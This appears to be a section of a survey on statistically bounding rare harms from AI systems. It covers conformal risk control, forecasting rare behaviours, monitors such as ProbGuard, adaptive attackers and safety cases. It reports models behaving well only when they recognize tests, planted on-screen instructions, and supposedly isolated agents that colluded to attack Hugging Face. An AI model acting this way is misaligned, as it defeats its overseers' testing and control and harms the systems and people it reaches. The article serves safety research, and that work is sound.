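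The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean for a service with a billion requests a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models receive billions of requests a day, compared with hundreds or thousands in a typical test set.

| Rate to promise | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for conformal risk control | Harmful outputs per day |
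|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 99 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 999 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 999,999 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 999,999,999 | 1 |

Someone also has to label all these tests. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, people would have to review about 3,000 false alarms from three million harmless outputs.

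A company can reduce the number of tests by splitting the rate into two factors, how often the model produces something harmful and how often the gate misses it. About 30,000 tests with no harmful output show that the model produces one less than once in 10,000 requests. The company can then collect harmful outputs, for instance by paying people to provoke them, and use 99 of them to set the gate so that it misses at most 1%. Multiplying the two factors gives a rate of one in a million. They don't need to be independent, because the second factor is the miss rate among harmful outputs.

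The saving comes from a new assumption that the harmful outputs in use resemble the ones the company collected. If users find other kinds, the 1% no longer applies and the company is left with one in 10,000.

### Forecasting harms that never appeared in the tests

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each test by measuring a probability. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still have a small one. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

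1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few of the worst prompts often account for most of this risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt will be as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. They fit this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n. The forecast below is for a made-up case where −ln Q(n) halves with every tenfold increase in n.

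| Number of prompts | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% | Forecast |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would very probably have produced no harmful output, but the curve predicts that a set of 100,000 prompts would include one that elicits harmful output about one time in seven.

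They tested this on requests for instructions concerning 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with prompts written by a language model. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts instead of only those with the highest probabilities, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence. A smaller, more realistic experiment sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that experiment, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

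A forecast that is too low a third of the time can't serve as the α in a contract, but it can give a warning before release when ordinary testing has found nothing. The method also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues expect it to extend to billions of requests but could not check this.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, studied much rarer events in much smaller models. It compared two approaches to estimating how often a model with one, two or four layers, given random input, would rank a particular token as most likely. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion runs per input distribution, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually have returned an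 estimate of zero.

Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to trigger the event, then weights each hit to correct for this. If an input is drawn 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, each hit on it counts as one thousandth of a hit. Activation extrapolation splits the model's final internal state on each run into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial states. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling.

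Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, so it is at least as hard as searching for failures directly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest tokens the method often finds no such inputs and returns an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake in a safety assessment. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule could not handle zeros, so they first adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown for a deployed model.

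Parulekar and Liu's method divides the event into levels. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six successive levels, the event has a probability of one in a million, though no single step is rare. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the method did better than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. These tests covered only one output token from tiny models, and the results are estimates without an upper limit that a contract could state.

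### Predicting harm while an agent is working

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance of harm from the agent's current situation, so that a monitor can step in early. Experts choose yes-or-no features, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. They then state which combinations are unsafe. The method uses recorded runs to estimate how often the agent moves from one combination to another, which gives a Markov chain, a probabilistic automaton without open choices. At every step, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe combination. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

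In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor reduced unsafe runs but also completed tasks.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving simulator. At θ = 0.7, it gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario they tried. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms and its longest warning was 15.84 seconds, but in three of the seven dangerous scenarios the warning came less than one second before the violation.

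The threshold is not a guarantee, since 14% of runs were still unsafe with θ = 0.9 and warnings. Each chain came from 30 recorded runs, but Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that getting within 10 percentage points of the true probability with 95% confidence takes 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving model and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. That calculation also assumes that the chain describes the agent correctly, so it would not detect the error in the earlier example, where the chain used a single drafting state whether or not the search had found the right page.

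Conformal risk control could provide a guarantee for the version of the monitor that stops the agent. Raising θ never makes the monitor stop an agent later, so it never increases the share of unsafe runs. A company could replay recorded runs, see which ones the monitor would have stopped in time, and choose θ by the usual formula. If the Markov chain were wrong, the agent would complete fewer tasks, but the limit on unsafe runs would still hold for exchangeable runs. This doesn't work for the version that warns, because a recording doesn't show what the agent would have done after a warning.

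### Users who search for failures

A harm rate averaged over ordinary prompts is a poor measure of the risk from people who want the system to fail. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful answer 1% of the time and all others never do. The average rate is one in a million. But a user who finds such a prompt and tries it 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer. With 500 tries, the chance is more than 99%. People also share prompts that work, so a prompt that was one in 10,000 during testing can become common within days.

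The defender can respond by calibrating on whole attacks instead of single prompts. Each attack includes as many attempts as a user may make, and it counts as a failure if any attempt succeeds. The limit on attempts then becomes part of the contract. An attacker with five attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, succeeds about 5% of the time. The guarantee requires the testers' attacks to be exchangeable with future ones, but real attackers can study the finished system and choose attacks the testers missed. Jones and colleagues list adaptive users as a case their forecasts do not cover.

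Developers can recalibrate on new attacks once someone has noticed and labelled them. Rahman and colleagues did so for their limits by role, but had to block or change most harmless fields to stay within the limit. Methods that drop exchangeability, such as Conformal Selective Acting, need a correct verdict on every proposed action. They also learn from failures, which is acceptable for wrong trivia answers but not for a harm that must never happen.

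CORA partly defends against instructions that attackers plant on the screen by freezing the user's original goal and treating any text on the screen as evidence about the situation, never as an instruction. Without this defense, calibration required a much stricter threshold to stay within the limit. For new apps and devices, Feng and colleagues propose weighting calibration steps by how common each app has become. Like other weights of this kind, these assume that the risk of a given step in a given app stays the same, but an attacker has an incentive to change it.

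### Models that recognize tests

Exchangeability can fail even if the prompts don't change, because the model may behave differently when it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that models sometimes recognize tests and behave differently as a result. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, even a million tests without harmful behavior would not bound how often it behaves harmfully in deployment.

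Calibrating on real traffic leaves no test for the model to recognize. This works for frequent, minor harms that a company can label afterwards and tolerate while it learns. It doesn't work for a disaster, which could happen while the company is still collecting the calibration data.

Wu and Hilton suggest another approach for deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs of whether it is being trained or deployed and behaves well only in training. Testers could define a distribution broad enough to give nonzero probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on that distribution.

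This needs methods for very rare events. Suppose inputs that look like real use make up one millionth of the broad distribution, and the model misbehaves on 1% of them. Its rate of misbehavior over the whole distribution is then one in 100 million. To rule out a rate that high by plain sampling, testers would need about 300 million clean runs. Importance sampling would help only if it found the inputs that look real. Activation extrapolation doesn't have to find them, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in it even though it performed worse.

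### When the average is the wrong quantity

Conformal risk control gives the same guarantee to two systems with the same average rate of harm, even if one is much more likely to have many failures at once. Consider 1,000 copies of an agent, each of which fails in one run out of 1,000. If the copies fail independently, about one fails in each round, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same round is about one in ten million. If they all fail for the same reason, none fail in 999 rounds out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail in the remaining round.

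The second pattern occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Tests of single agents could not have measured the risk of such cooperation. Because the agents communicated, their runs would not have counted as 1,200 independent tests either.

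A company can treat the whole fleet as one example and count a loss whenever the fleet does serious damage. The guarantee then holds even if the agents influence each other. But limiting the probability of serious damage to 1% takes at least 99 trials of the whole fleet without such damage, and limiting it to one in a million takes at least 999,999.

Weighting harms by severity can require as many calibration examples as guaranteeing a low rate of harm. Conformal risk control accepts any bounded loss, so a developer can assign a disaster a larger loss than a rude reply. But the formula adds the largest possible loss, B, to the total loss on the calibration set. If a rude reply has a loss of 1 and a disaster has a loss of a million, keeping the expected loss at or below 1 requires at least 999,999 calibration examples, even if every one of them has zero loss.

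An average rate is the right measure for harms that are frequent, limited and reversible, because the total damage depends on how many occur. For irreparable harms, the relevant measure is the probability of at least one occurrence. At a rate of one in a million per use, that probability is 63% over a million independent uses.

### Proofs and safety cases

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI to avoid relying on test samples. It has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a quantitative bound that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In contract terms, the world model is part of the assumption A, and the specification is the guarantee G. A proof covers every input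 the world model allows, including those an attacker would choose, and it holds whether or not the system recognizes tests.

Critics, among them Andrew Dickson in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, reply that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Engineers can write down the physics of a braking system, but nobody has a comparable description of how people react to persuasive text or of all the ways software on the internet can fail. Supporters can answer that a world model may cautiously allow for many possibilities, and that guarantees may be probabilistic. That helps most when the system has few possible actions and their effects are well understood. For a general assistant, a world model cautious enough to be trustworthy may rule out nearly everything useful.

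Others give statistical evidence a smaller role. In September 2026, OpenAI treated it as one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other parts can be limits on who gets access, isolation from the internet, or a monitor that can stop the system. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have long relied on safety cases.

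A safety case may estimate how often harmful attempts go undetected by multiplying how often an agent makes them by how often a monitor misses them. This is sound only if the attempts used to test the monitor resemble the ones that occur in use. If the developer staged the test attempts, the developer also needs a separate reason to believe that real ones would look the same.
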